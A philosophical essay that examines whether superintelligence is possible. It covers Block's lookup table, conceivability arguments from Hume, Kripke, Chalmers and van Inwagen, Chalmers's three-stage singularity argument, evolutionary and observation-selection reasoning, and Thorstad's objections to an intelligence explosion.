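1. If intelligence were simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says, anything with that capacity would be intelligent.
2. The table machine has that capacity.
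3. The machine has "the intelligence of a toaster".
4. Therefore intelligence also depends on how a system produces its responses.

To support the third premise, Block compares the machine to a man called Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other, so his play is no evidence that he is good at chess. Similarly, when the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block would still call the machine unintelligent even if a cosmic accident, rather than programmers, had produced the same table, because all the machine does is look things up.

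Block says it would be crude chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent merely because their minds worked differently from ours. He also accepts that engineers might build a truly intelligent machine by giving it general ways to learn and solve problems, and that its intelligence would then be its own. His conclusion excludes one way of producing superhuman performance and leaves open whether machines could achieve it in other ways.

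Legg and Hutter reply that they don't care whether an agent relies on a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know what a machine could do. But Bostrom defines a superintelligence as "an intellect". If Block is right, the table isn't an intellect, so it meets only the performance part of Bostrom's definition. Chalmers avoids this difficulty by defining intelligence in terms of behaviour, so that the table counts as intelligent.

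The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a compromise in which a system is intelligent if it responds sensibly without needing exponentially growing resources. Block answers that anyone who accepts this has already conceded his main point, since it makes intelligence depend on what happens inside the system. He also asks whether the system has to avoid exponential growth altogether or only postpone it for long enough. Human brains may only postpone it, so people might not count as intelligent under the strict version, while a variant of his lookup table might count as intelligent under the looser one.

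He then describes a machine that escapes the condition. It imitates a person by calculating the movements of every particle in the person's body. The same equipment can run the simulation for an hour or a decade, because it solves the same equations again and again. Block thinks this machine isn't intelligent either, but he admits that his case is incomplete. I find it much less convincing than his case against the table, because the simulation would contain processes that correspond to everything the person's brain does, while the table contains only the results.

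### From a table to an aligned superintelligence

The same method offers a quick argument that an *aligned* superintelligence, one that acts as people would want, is possible:

1. Some outcome is the best that a group of humans could bring about by speaking, typing and moving their hands.
2. A finite table can list the actions that would lead to it, including what to do in each situation along the way.
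3. A computer program can follow any finite table.
4. A program that brings about the best outcome is an aligned superintelligence.
5. Therefore an aligned superintelligence is possible.

Like the argument for the table of unsurpassed replies, this argument is nonconstructive, because it claims that a suitable program exists without identifying one. The fourth step is the weakest. If the best outcome were easy to reach, it might be brought about by a very simple program that nobody would call superintelligent. The argument shows that some program is compatible with the best outcome, but the dispute is about programs that also far outperform humans. Someone who believes that every such program would cause a disaster can accept the first three steps without changing their mind.

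The existence of a function in mathematics also doesn't guarantee that any arrangement of matter could compute it. If the world had only ten possible states, there would be 2^10 = 1,024 functions that assign a yes or a no to each state, but ten states can't contain a different machine for each function. However many states there are, there are always more of these functions.

A real machine would also affect the world in ways not listed in its table of actions. It would use energy, give off heat and take time to produce each answer, and correct advice may be useless if it arrives a day late. An outcome that humans could reach without the machine may be out of reach once the machine exists. To repair the argument, one would have to include the machine in the description of the world and show that the best outcome is still available. The argument would then depend on facts about physics and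 what people want.

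## Arguments from conceivability to metaphysical possibility

The lookup table supports the claim that superhuman performance is a consistent idea. It doesn't follow that anything could have fitted the idea, since Kripke's gold with atomic number 78 is consistent but impossible. Philosophers have traditionally tried to close this gap by asking what people can conceive. David Hume called it an established maxim that "nothing we imagine is absolutely impossible", and he concluded that there could be a golden mountain because we can form the idea of one. The same reasoning about superintelligence is:

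1. Superintelligence is conceivable.
2. Whatever is conceivable is metaphysically possible.
3. Therefore superintelligence is metaphysically possible.

This argument is a reconstruction, and well-known defenders of its conclusion rely on different premises. In a March 2019 discussion with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, reported in Edge's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, Chalmers started from the claim that the hundred billion or so human minds that have existed occupy a tiny corner of the space of possible minds. Dennett argued that conscious AI is possible because humans are conscious and are themselves "robots made of robots made of robots". *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), which argues that even AGI is impossible, takes the main opposing theoretical argument to be that a computer could do whatever a brain does, because brains are physical systems and computers can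 do whatever physical systems do.

All of these arguments rely on facts about people or brains, but an argument from conceivability does not. Many people probably have a similar thought, that a superintelligence must be possible in principle because they have seen one in films.

### What it takes to conceive of something

In 2002 Chalmers distinguished several kinds of conceivability. A claim is *negatively* conceivable if reasoning alone does not rule it out, and *positively* conceivable if someone can coherently imagine a situation in which it is true. Both kinds come in two strengths. A claim is *prima facie* conceivable if it passes the test on first appearances, and *ideally* conceivable if no better reasoning would reverse the result.

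Prima facie negative conceivability is a very easy standard to meet. All ten claims about which digit of pi is in decimal place 10^100 meet it, although only one of them is possible.

Superintelligence passes it too, because nobody has derived a contradiction from Bostrom's definition. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen uses a map to explain why this sort of result proves little. As *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021) explains, the map labels some islands "uninhabitable" but isn't meant to label every uninhabitable island. A missing label is therefore no reason to think that somebody could live on an island, even though the label is a good reason to think that nobody could.

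The failure to find a contradiction in the idea of superintelligence would be better evidence that it is possible if people had looked hard for one. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri similarly argue in *Moderate Modal Skepticism* that a long record of failed attempts to disprove a complex theory can be powerful evidence that it is consistent. Mathematicians have tested the standard axioms of set theory in this way for about a century, but critics have tested the idea of superintelligence much less. Even long reflection can miss a contradiction. Gottlob Frege worked for years on his principles about sets before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them.

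Positive conceivability is harder to achieve and is better evidence of possibility. Stephen Yablo proposed an influential test for it in 1993, which *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* quotes and defends. On this test, a claim is conceivable for me if "I can imagine a world that I take to verify" it. To verify a claim, the imagined situation has to settle that the claim is true, not just provide evidence for it. For example, a person can imagine mathematicians announcing that Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is false, but if the conjecture is true, the imagined mathematicians have made a mistake.

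The situation also has to stay coherent as someone fills in the details, and it may not, even if each part is coherent on its own. In the Grim Reaper paradox, you are alive at noon. One reaper will kill you at 1 p.m. if you are still alive then, a second will do the same at 12:30, a third at 12:15, and so on without end, with the time since noon halving at each step. You can't be alive at any moment after noon, because some reaper would already have reached you. But no reaper can have killed you, because another would always have reached you first. The series is therefore impossible, even though each reaper is easy to imagine.

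People often imagine a superintelligence by combining parts in this way. They start with a superhuman mathematician, add a superhuman doctor and a superhuman diplomat, and assume that one machine could be all three. The lookup table shows at least one way to combine these abilities without conflict.

The obvious way to define ideal conceivability is by what an ideal reasoner would find conceivable. This definition creates a problem peculiar to arguments for the possibility of superintelligence, because they would assume from the start that the idea of a mind far better than ours makes sense. Chalmers avoids the definition for a related reason, since for every possible reasoner there may be a better one. He requires only that better reasoning would not overturn the judgment that something is conceivable. That reasoning could be ordinary human reasoning carried on for longer, so his version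 doesn't assume what the argument is supposed to prove.

### Imagining a machine and imagining its achievements

Most pictures of a superintelligence show what it achieves, such as curing diseases, proving theorems and ending wars. Someone could imagine all this without imagining a superintelligence, because the machine might have a staff of experts behind it, or its makers might be frauds. In the late eighteenth century, a supposed chess-playing automaton known as the Mechanical Turk toured Europe and beat most of its opponents, but a human player was hiding inside it.

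We can exclude these alternatives by also imagining that nobody is hiding anywhere, that the successes continue for decades, and that the machine would have succeeded at countless tasks that nobody set. This situation contains a superintelligence if intelligence consists in how well a system performs or would perform, but it may leave the question open if intelligence requires something else, such as understanding.

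We have still not said how the machine works. Nobody can imagine a whole world in full detail, so Yablo distinguishes between imagining a feature *as determinate* and imagining it *determinately*. We do only the first when we imagine a tiger that has some definite number of stripes without deciding how many. *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* points out that such omissions must have limits, or people could dismiss any awkward detail in the same way. The number of stripes makes no difference to whether such a tiger could exist, but a machine's inner workings are different, because perhaps none could produce the results we have imagined.

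The lookup table partly answers this worry. Anyone can understand how it works, and we can treat its entries like the tiger's stripes, as definite but unknown. We still need to suppose that suitable entries exist, and in medicine that depends on biology. But because the question is about metaphysical possibility, we can imagine a different biology, in which every disease has a cure that is simple to apply and extremely hard to find.

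Bostrom's definition compares a machine with humans, so it would be too easy to satisfy in a possible world where humans are less capable. Suppose that in some possible world no human ever develops beyond the abilities of a five-year-old in our world. A machine with the abilities of an ordinary adult from our world would greatly exceed the humans there in virtually every domain, but nobody would accept this as proof that superintelligence is possible. The definition therefore has to refer to the level that humans have reached in the actual world, even when the machine exists in a world with other humans or none.

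Hume also drew conclusions from what people can't imagine. He held that a mountain without a valley is impossible because we can form no idea of one. This seems reasonable in his example, where the meanings of the words explain why we fail. But Dennett warned in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) against mistaking a failure of imagination for an insight into necessity. Some people can't imagine how a collection of circuits could understand a joke, but it is just as hard to imagine how a collection of neurons could, and human brains do. For the same reason, the fact that nobody can picture the thoughts of a mind beyond human understanding doesn't show that such a mind is impossible.

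### Water that is not H2O

The standard counterexamples to Hume's maxim come from Kripke. On his view, water is essentially H2O, just as gold essentially has atomic number 79. But in 1700, before chemists had discovered water's composition, anyone could have imagined that it would turn out to be some other substance, which philosophers call XYZ. "Water is XYZ" therefore seems conceivable but impossible, and the argument's second premise is false as it stands.

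Chalmers repairs the premise with a more exact version of the distinction that he and Jackson draw for gold. Imagine a world where XYZ fills the rivers and falls as rain. We can treat that world as *actual* by supposing that our own world turns out to be like that, in which case we should say that water is XYZ. Or we can treat it as *counterfactual* by taking for granted that water is H2O and supposing that XYZ had filled the rivers instead. We should then say that the rivers would have contained something that looked like water but wasn't.

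| How we treat the world with XYZ in its rivers | "Water is H2O" | "Water is XYZ" |
|---|---|---|
| As actual | False | True |
| As counterfactual | True | False |

Chalmers calls a claim *primarily* conceivable if we can imagine a situation that makes it true when we treat the situation as actual, and *secondarily* conceivable if we can do so when we treat the situation as counterfactual. A person in 1700 who imagined that water was XYZ imagined a world that is possible, and was wrong only to describe it as a way that water could have been.

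Chalmers's version of the premise is that if a claim is ideally, positively and primarily conceivable, then it is true in some metaphysically possible world when we treat that world as actual. He considers this almost certainly true. It is much harder to apply than Hume's maxim, because nobody can be certain of having reached the ideal standard. But Chalmers thinks that still being able to positively conceive of something after careful reflection is an extremely good guide to its possibility.

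One way to test such a principle is to see whether it supports both sides of a dispute. Van Inwagen gives two arguments about the self. The premises of the first are that I could exist without anything material existing and that whatever is immaterial is essentially immaterial, and the conclusion is that I am not a material thing. The second starts from the premise that I could exist without anything immaterial existing, and parallel steps lead to the conclusion that I am a material thing. Many people find both starting premises conceivable, but the conclusions contradict each other.

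A sceptic could try to do the same with superintelligence:

1. It is conceivable that superintelligence is impossible.
2. Whatever is conceivable is possible.
3. Therefore it is possible that superintelligence is impossible.
4. Whatever is possibly impossible is impossible.
5. Therefore superintelligence is impossible.

The fourth step holds in the standard logic of metaphysical possibility, where what is possible doesn't vary from one possible world to another. But the sceptic's argument is weaker than the original. We can imagine, at least in outline, a situation that contains a superintelligent machine, but it is hard to see what imagined situation would show such a machine to be impossible. Imagining a world that never contains one wouldn't show this, because something can be possible without ever existing. Positive conceivability can therefore be used to support the original argument,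 while the sceptic's first premise is supported only by negative conceivability.

### What "intelligence" refers to

Kripke's examples depend on words such as "water" and "gold", which refer to substances with a hidden nature. The word "corkscrew", by contrast, refers to a tool for removing corks, and no discovery about what these tools are made of could show that they are not really corkscrews. If "intelligence" means performance, it is like "corkscrew". A world that contains a superintelligence when we treat it as actual then also contains one when we treat it as counterfactual, so primary and secondary conceivability agree and Kripke's counterexamples don't affect the argument. This makes the inference from conceivability to possibility fairly safe. The main remaining danger is a hidden contradiction in the idea of superintelligence, like the one Leibniz found in the idea of the fastest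 motion.

Some people use "intelligence" more like "water". The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats it as a label for whatever in human brains explains our advantage over chimpanzees. If scientists discovered that the explanation is a chemical process that occurs only in living cells, then an electronic computer could not be intelligent in this sense, however well it performed, just as XYZ could not be water. But the discovery would change only what we call the computer. A machine that outdid everyone at science and strategy would still be possible, and people would have the same reasons to want it or fear it.

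The difficulty is more serious if superintelligence requires understanding or consciousness, which is one way to read Bostrom's word "intellect". In 1980 John Searle asked readers to imagine a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. Chinese speakers outside pass in written questions. The person follows the rules to pass back other symbols, and the answers are as good as a native speaker's. The person has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, but still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. A common reply is that the whole system, of which the person is only one part, understands Chinese.

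With a better rulebook, Searle's room could produce superhuman answers. Searle and his critics could imagine that room in the same detail and still disagree about whether it contained a superintelligence in this mental sense. More facts about the rules or the answers would not settle the disagreement. But Searle's argument doesn't rule out all artificial minds. He regarded brains as machines and accepted that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain could think.

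Philosophers also dispute the step from conceivability to possibility in debates about consciousness. A *zombie*, in these debates, is a creature that is physically identical to a conscious person but has no experiences. Chalmers argues that zombies are conceivable and therefore possible, and that physicalism, the view that the physical facts settle all the others, is therefore false. Some physicalists agree that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. They hold that any creature physically identical to a conscious person must also be conscious, even though nobody could work this out by reasoning alone.

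We can conceive of a superhuman machine, specified down to the position of every particle, either as conscious or as not conscious. If Chalmers is right about zombies and both suppositions remain conceivable on ideal reflection, both are possible. There could then be a conscious superintelligence, though perhaps only in a world with different laws connecting matter to experience. If the physicalists are right, one of the two suppositions is impossible, and we can't find out which by imagining them. Anyone who defines superintelligence as conscious therefore needs to answer these physicalists before using the argument.

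### Possibilities remote from ordinary life

Even if "intelligence" means performance, van Inwagen would doubt that people can conceive of a superintelligence in the way the argument requires. He accepts that we know about many unrealised possibilities. For example, a table could have stood two feet to the left of where it is, and John F. Kennedy could have died of natural causes. But in "Modal Epistemology" (1998) he argued that our ability to judge what is possible doesn't extend to matters remote from ordinary life. He compared it to the ability to judge distances by eye, which works well for nearby objects but which people before modern science wrongly trusted to tell them how far away the stars were.

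One of van Inwagen's examples is a thick sheet of solid iron that people can see through. He thinks that philosophers who believe they can already conceive of it "are fooling themselves", as Visser (2019) reports. They might imagine a scientist accepting a Nobel Prize for creating transparent iron and holding up something that looks like a sheet of glass. Van Inwagen replies that the object might well be glass and the ceremony a practical joke, since nothing in the imagined scene settles the matter. To imagine transparent iron, we would have to work out its structure in as much detail as physicists need when they try to explain superconductivity.

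Heimir Geirsson objected that by this standard we wouldn't know that Kennedy could have died naturally either. To imagine a complete world in which he did, we would have to decide whether Jackie Kennedy still married Aristotle Onassis, and perhaps what the wedding was like. Geirsson concluded that van Inwagen asks for too much, since we obviously don't need those details. He held that imagining something always gives us at least some reason to believe it is possible.

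*Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* accepts that van Inwagen's standard threatens everyday knowledge, but rejects Geirsson's alternative because people can imagine disproving Goldbach's conjecture, and this gives them no reason to think that it could be false. The paper also finds some demands for detail more reasonable than others. Jackie Kennedy's second wedding has no bearing on how her first husband could have died. But a cow's DNA clearly matters to whether there could be naturally purple cows, which van Inwagen also doubts that we know. The paper suggests that we can sometimes fill in missing details by analogy with things that exist, such as mandrills, whose skin is naturally red and blue.

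In *Van Inwagen's modal skepticism*, Hawke (2011) defends a version of van Inwagen's position. He allows imagination to support a claim if it follows from other claims that are true in the imagined situation and are each less controversial. *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* objects that claims can be individually uncontroversial without being possible together. The Grim Reapers are an extreme example. The same objection applies to superintelligence, whose separate abilities are less controversial than their combination.

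Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri question van Inwagen's assumption that we learn what is possible by imagining complete possible worlds. They think it is unclear whether there are any such worlds, just as it is unclear whether time is made up of durationless instants. If there are, philosophers usually define them in terms of possibility, so it would make more sense to learn what is possible first and then draw conclusions about possible worlds.

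They prefer Timothy Williamson's method. We suppose that something is the case, work out what else would be true, and conclude that it is possible if a thorough search turns up no contradiction. This is easiest for small changes. If I suppose that I drank one more cup of coffee today, I can keep nearly all my other beliefs, including those about the laws of nature. The more a supposition differs from the way things are, the fewer beliefs I can keep, and the harder it becomes to work out the consequences.

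On this account, a possibility is hard to know about if it is far from actuality, which is different from being far from everyday life. Physics textbooks describe many states that never occur and have nothing to do with daily life, yet physicists know that these states are possible. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri agree with van Inwagen that his examples are difficult and that people should be humble about them, but they don't think he has shown that nobody could ever know whether transparent iron is possible.

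### How remote superintelligence is

Superintelligence was remote from most people's concerns when van Inwagen published his paper in 1998, and it is less so now that politicians and newspapers discuss it. Public interest has no bearing on whether superintelligence is metaphysically possible, which is a reason to prefer Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri's measure.

By that measure, some forms of superintelligence are more remote than others. A good scientist's mind running a million times faster than a human's differs from an actual mind mainly in speed, so we can take most of the details from the actual one. It is much harder to fill in the details of a machine with ideas no human could learn.

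Superintelligence is also less narrowly specified than transparent iron. Transparent iron has to be iron, so whether it is possible depends on what iron atoms can do, whereas a superintelligence could be made of any material and work in any way. Showing that superintelligence is impossible therefore requires ruling out every design, since a single working one would show that it is possible.

We can even choose a world so simple that we know exactly how everything in it works. One example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970. It is an endless grid of squares, each live or dead. At every step, a live square stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and otherwise dies. A dead square becomes live if exactly three of its neighbours are live. These are the only rules, but some patterns of squares work as general-purpose computers. A large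 enough pattern could therefore run any program, including one that looks up replies in an enormous table, and the endless grid has room for it. Such a world would have no patients or diplomats, so we would have to judge the pattern by the answers it would give if it were fed questions from our world.

This comes closer than any imagined prize ceremony to meeting van Inwagen's demand for detail about how the machine works. The table's entries remain unknown, but we know what kind of thing they are and how the pattern would use them. He could still object that we can't know that such a world is possible. According to Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri, he thinks we can't know that the laws of physics could have been different, and a world that followed Conway's rules would have very different laws. Shoemaker, who held that properties could not have had other causal powers, would also resist the idea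 that we could simply replace our world's laws with Conway's.

### A possibility that may need other laws of nature

Most philosophers don't share these doubts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* explains, they usually take metaphysical possibility to be unrestricted by the laws of nature. If they are right and intelligence means performance, the argument is good support for the claim that a superintelligence could have existed. But a superintelligence may be possible only in a world like Conway's. Chalmers himself finds it very implausible that conceivability guarantees physical possibility, since we can easily conceive of an object moving faster than light.

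To get a stronger conclusion, we could try to imagine a superintelligence in our own universe, under its actual laws. We would then have to consider how much energy the machine uses, how it gets rid of heat and how quickly signals travel between its parts. We can't find out by imagination alone whether a design meets these constraints; we have to do the physics. In his paper on the singularity, Chalmers judged it unlikely that human processing is close to the limits of what is physically possible. We can assess that judgement only by studying brains and the laws of our universe. If we could show from such evidence that a superintelligence is physically possible, it would follow that one is metaphysically possible, and we would no longer need the argument from conceivability.

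## Arguments from actual minds and machines

The safest rule for reasoning about possibility is that whatever has happened was possible, and philosophers who disagree about conceivability still accept it. The rule also supports a stronger conclusion than conceivability does, because anything that has happened took place under the actual laws of nature and so was physically possible. If people brought it about on purpose, it was also technically feasible.

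Human-level intelligence is physically possible, because humans have it, and superhuman play at Go is feasible, because engineers built AlphaGo. These examples don't settle whether superintelligence is possible, because no known machine meets Bostrom's definition. Shulman and Bostrom report in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that the roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI to flight, since birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it. But in 1900 the existence of birds didn't prove that an aircraft could fly faster than sound. To show that superintelligence is possible, we need some way to reason from actual minds to better ones.

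### What similar things have done

The philosopher Sonia Roca-Royes proposed one in 2017. Roca-Royes (2023), in *Inductive Knowability of the Modal*, restates it with the example of a six-hour cardiac arrest. We know that we could survive one because somebody else has. Applied to an unbroken wooden table, the reasoning is:

1. Another wooden table broke, so it was possible for that table to break.
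2. Things that are alike in the relevant respects have the same causal powers and are open to the same effects.
3. Therefore any wooden table can break.
4. This table is wooden.
5. Therefore this table can break, even if it never does.

The second step, like all induction, assumes that nature is uniform. It concerns what things can do under the actual laws, so the conclusion is about physical possibility.

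Much depends on which similarities are relevant. In *Extending Similarity-Based Epistemology of Modality with Models*, Sjölin Wirling (2022) imagines a young stallion, Joey, who has never jumped a 1.3-metre fence. Other horses of his breed and size have, including a mare called Clover, so Joey could too. Clover has also given birth to a foal, but that is no reason to think Joey could. If no similar horse has ever jumped 2.55 metres, we have no grounds for believing either that Joey could or that he couldn't.

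Superintelligence looks like the 2.55-metre fence. But the stock of actual cases can grow. Roca-Royes illustrates this with van Inwagen's purple cow. No mammal we know of is naturally purple, so we can't tell by this method whether a cow could be. If about 80 per cent of furred species had some purple members, we could conclude that a brown cow might have been purple, even if no cow had ever been purple. Similarly, each new kind of machine that engineers build is a new case to reason from.

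Sjölin Wirling adds that a scientific model can stand in for a missing case. Engineers built a hydraulic scale model of San Francisco Bay and changed the flow of water in it to learn what might happen in the Bay. In the same way, we might learn from a small AI system what a larger one could do, provided the two share whatever makes the small one succeed.

### Chalmers's argument in three stages

Chalmers also starts from actual minds. His argument goes from AI (human level) to AI+ (beyond the most intelligent human) and then to AI++ (far beyond). He gives two arguments for the first stage. The *emulation argument* is:

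1. The human brain is a machine, meaning a system of law-governed parts that interact in law-governed ways.
2. People will be able to emulate it, by simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour.
3. If they do, there will be AI.
4. Therefore there will be AI, unless something stops people from using this ability.

Every other organ of the body appears to be a machine, and Chalmers sees no reason to think the brain is different. The third premise follows from his decision to define intelligence by behaviour. Some critics think the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer could reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build a device that uses the same processes, since the argument doesn't require an AI to be an ordinary computer. The objection he takes most seriously is that something nonphysical, which nobody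 could reproduce, affects what the brain does. He is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but finds little evidence for this one.

The *evolution argument* is shorter:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution could do that, people can produce AI.
3. Therefore there will be AI, with the same exception as before.

Evolution had no intelligence or foresight to work with, and people have both, so Chalmers expects them to be much faster.

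The second stage depends on what Chalmers calls an *extendible method*, one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not such a method, since doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't clearly one either, because beyond a certain point, copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent. Machine learning is a better candidate, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Chalmers argues that AI will either come from an extendible method or help people find one, and that extending the method will produce AI+. A critic could claim that humans are as intelligent as anything can be, or that no easy path leads from minds like ours to better ones. Chalmers finds neither claim very plausible, but doesn't rule either out.

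In the third stage, AI+ leads to AI++ through Good's intelligence explosion. This requires a *proportionality thesis*: an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers admits that returns might diminish instead, so that a gain of 10 per cent in one generation leads to one of 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total improvement is then

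1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × …

which never reaches 1.22, however many generations there are. The machines would pass the human level and stop just above it.

All three conclusions are forecasts, since they say that there *will be* such machines. Each contains a weaker claim about what is possible.

| Stage | Possibility claim | What the forecast adds |
|---|---|---|
| AI | An artificial system could match an average human | People will be able to build one within centuries |
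| AI+ | An artificial system could exceed the most intelligent human | People will extend the method that produced AI, within decades |
| AI++ | An artificial system could far exceed the most intelligent human | Each generation of machines will design a better one, within decades |

Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, but his error about the date is very little evidence about whether one is possible. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but gave it a probability somewhere above one half by 2100. He also excludes what he calls defeaters, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research, which could keep superintelligence from ever existing without making it any less possible.

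AI++ could be possible without an intelligence explosion, but only if minds far better than ours are possible, which the existence of brains doesn't show.

### Limits on brains that machines need not share

In *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), the research group AI Impacts gives reasons to think AI could exceed human abilities. It defines "superhuman AI" as a set of systems that together match humans at virtually all tasks and substantially surpass them at some. This is easier to satisfy than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires surpassing humans by a large margin in virtually all domains.

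AI Impacts starts from brains as an existence proof, but notes that no single brain performs at the human level in this sense, because nobody is as good as the best surgeon, the best lawyer and the best cook. If a brain could hold only enough information for one career, a machine that could follow any career might need to be much larger than a brain. The existence proof is therefore the whole human population, which can do any task as well as its most proficient member.

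Humans seem to be near the limit of possible performance at some tasks. They can play noughts and crosses perfectly, and nobody could choose lunch from a menu much better than people already do. But humans were not near the limit at Go, and AI Impacts knows of no general reason to think the limit of intelligence is close to human level. Even where the result can't be improved, a machine might achieve it faster or more cheaply.

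Brains also evolved under restrictions that don't apply to machines. They had to run on scarce food and fit inside a head that a mother could give birth to, whereas a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. Electronic components work millions of times as fast as neurons, and machines can also send signals faster. Nerve signals travel at up to a few hundred metres a second, and light at 300 million. A signal moving at 100 metres a second takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide, and light travels 450 kilometres in that time.

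These figures show that physics allows systems that are larger and faster than brains, but not that such systems would think better. An elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as ours. Speed is a safer basis for an argument than size:

1. Human brains are physically possible.
2. Other components could do whatever processing in a brain accounts for its intelligent behaviour.
3. Components that work much faster than neurons exist.
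4. Nothing in physics prevents components of this kind from doing that processing much faster than a brain does.
5. Therefore a system with human abilities and much greater speed is physically possible.

The second premise is the emulation argument without its forecast. The fourth is needed because a system with fast parts isn't necessarily fast, but some estimates support it. According to Shulman and Bostrom, simulating a neuron takes about 1,000 calculations per second with a very simple model and about 1.2 million with an electrically realistic one. A human brain has roughly 10^11 neurons, so simulating all of them would take between 10^14 and 10^17 calculations per second. Running the realistic version a thousand times faster than a biological brain would take about 10^20. The K computer, the most powerful in the world when they wrote, performed 10^16, so ten thousand K computers would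 have had the capacity. Somebody would still have to connect them efficiently and know what to simulate, and a more detailed model could need several thousand times as much computation.

Even if such a system is physically possible, it may not be feasible to build. AI Impacts illustrates the difference with the water in Niagara Falls over the past ten minutes. That exact pattern of motion was possible, because it happened, but perhaps nobody will ever be able to repeat it. Someone would have to find out where all the water was and place it so precisely that small errors didn't grow and spoil the result.

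AI Impacts thinks neither problem applies to superhuman AI. This seems right about precision, because an enormous number of different machines would count as superhuman AI, while only one pattern of water counts as a repetition. It is less clear about the other problem, because "a program that negotiates better than any diplomat" describes what the program achieves but not how to write it. AI Impacts replies that existing systems already do many humanlike things, so it would be surprising if doing them better required completely different methods.

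### What evolution shows about difficulty

Chalmers argues from evolution that our own existence is evidence that intelligence isn't too hard to produce. Shulman and Bostrom point out a flaw by comparing two hypotheses. Intelligence may be *non-hard*, developing on most planets with life, or *hard*, requiring extraordinary luck and developing on only one such planet in 10^1000. On either hypothesis, all intelligent beings who evolve will find that evolution succeeded on their planet. This is an *observation selection effect*, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to observe the outcome.

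How much the effect matters depends on an unsettled question about probability. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find that your room is one of the first ten. Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all actual observers. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, and had a 1 per cent chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is now 100/101. If you add the *Self-Indication Assumption*, your existence favours hypotheses with more observers, so tails is a hundred times as likely as heads before you look at the room number. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms cancels this out, leaving heads and tails equally likely.

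The Self-Indication Assumption implies that our existence strongly favours non-hard intelligence, because under that hypothesis there would be 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence. If we assume only self-sampling and treat ourselves as a sample of evolved intelligent beings, our existence doesn't favour either hypothesis.

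Other facts about evolution are more informative. Octopuses have memory, visual communication and tool use, yet their last common ancestor with humans was a wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants also developed impressive abilities separately from us. Humans could have evolved on a planet where the octopuses were stupid, so the selection effect doesn't explain away this evidence. However, none of these animals reached the human level, and they all inherited nervous systems from a shared ancestor, whose evolution of a nervous system may have been the lucky step.

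The timing of our evolution helps with the last step. Suppose thieves each have one hour to open several locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. On average, their hard locks each take about the same time, however hard each one is, and about that much time is left at the end. Earth had perhaps 1.1 billion of its roughly 5.5 billion habitable years left when humans appeared, which suggests that our evolution involved only a few extremely improbable steps. In a model by the economist Robin Hanson with seven such steps, only 21 per cent of the planets that produce intelligence do so as early as Earth did. Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one such step came in the six million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees.

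Shulman and Bostrom also consider whether engineers could rerun evolution on computers. Simulating a billion years of nervous systems in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 calculations per second, which even a century of further progress at the usual rate would not provide. Engineers could skip much of what evolution did, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom can't say whether this would reduce the computation by a factor of 10^5 or 10^25.

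These arguments concern how hard it is to produce intelligence. Even if intelligence arises on only one planet in 10^1000, it has arisen on this one, so human-level minds are physically possible. The selection effect also doesn't weaken the evidence from machines, because humans would exist whether or not their engineers had succeeded at anything. A successful machine therefore provides evidence about difficulty that human evolution can't.

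### Thorstad's objections to sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) attacks the third stage of Chalmers's argument. The hypothesis is that an intelligence explosion will quickly make machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that the notion of "general intelligence" makes sense and that machines may come close to the human level, and he raises five objections to the growth that the hypothesis predicts.

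He first asks for evidence in proportion to the claim. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. But rapid growth often slows down. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026.

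Good ideas also become harder to find, because the easier ones are found first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Thorstad thinks that replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't solve this, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

His third reason is bottlenecks. If one step takes a tenth of a process's total time and can't be sped up, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast, even if every other step becomes instantaneous. Building factories and generating power may be such steps.

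The fourth reason is that growth runs into physical limits. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more tightly makes circuits overheat.

Finally, exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

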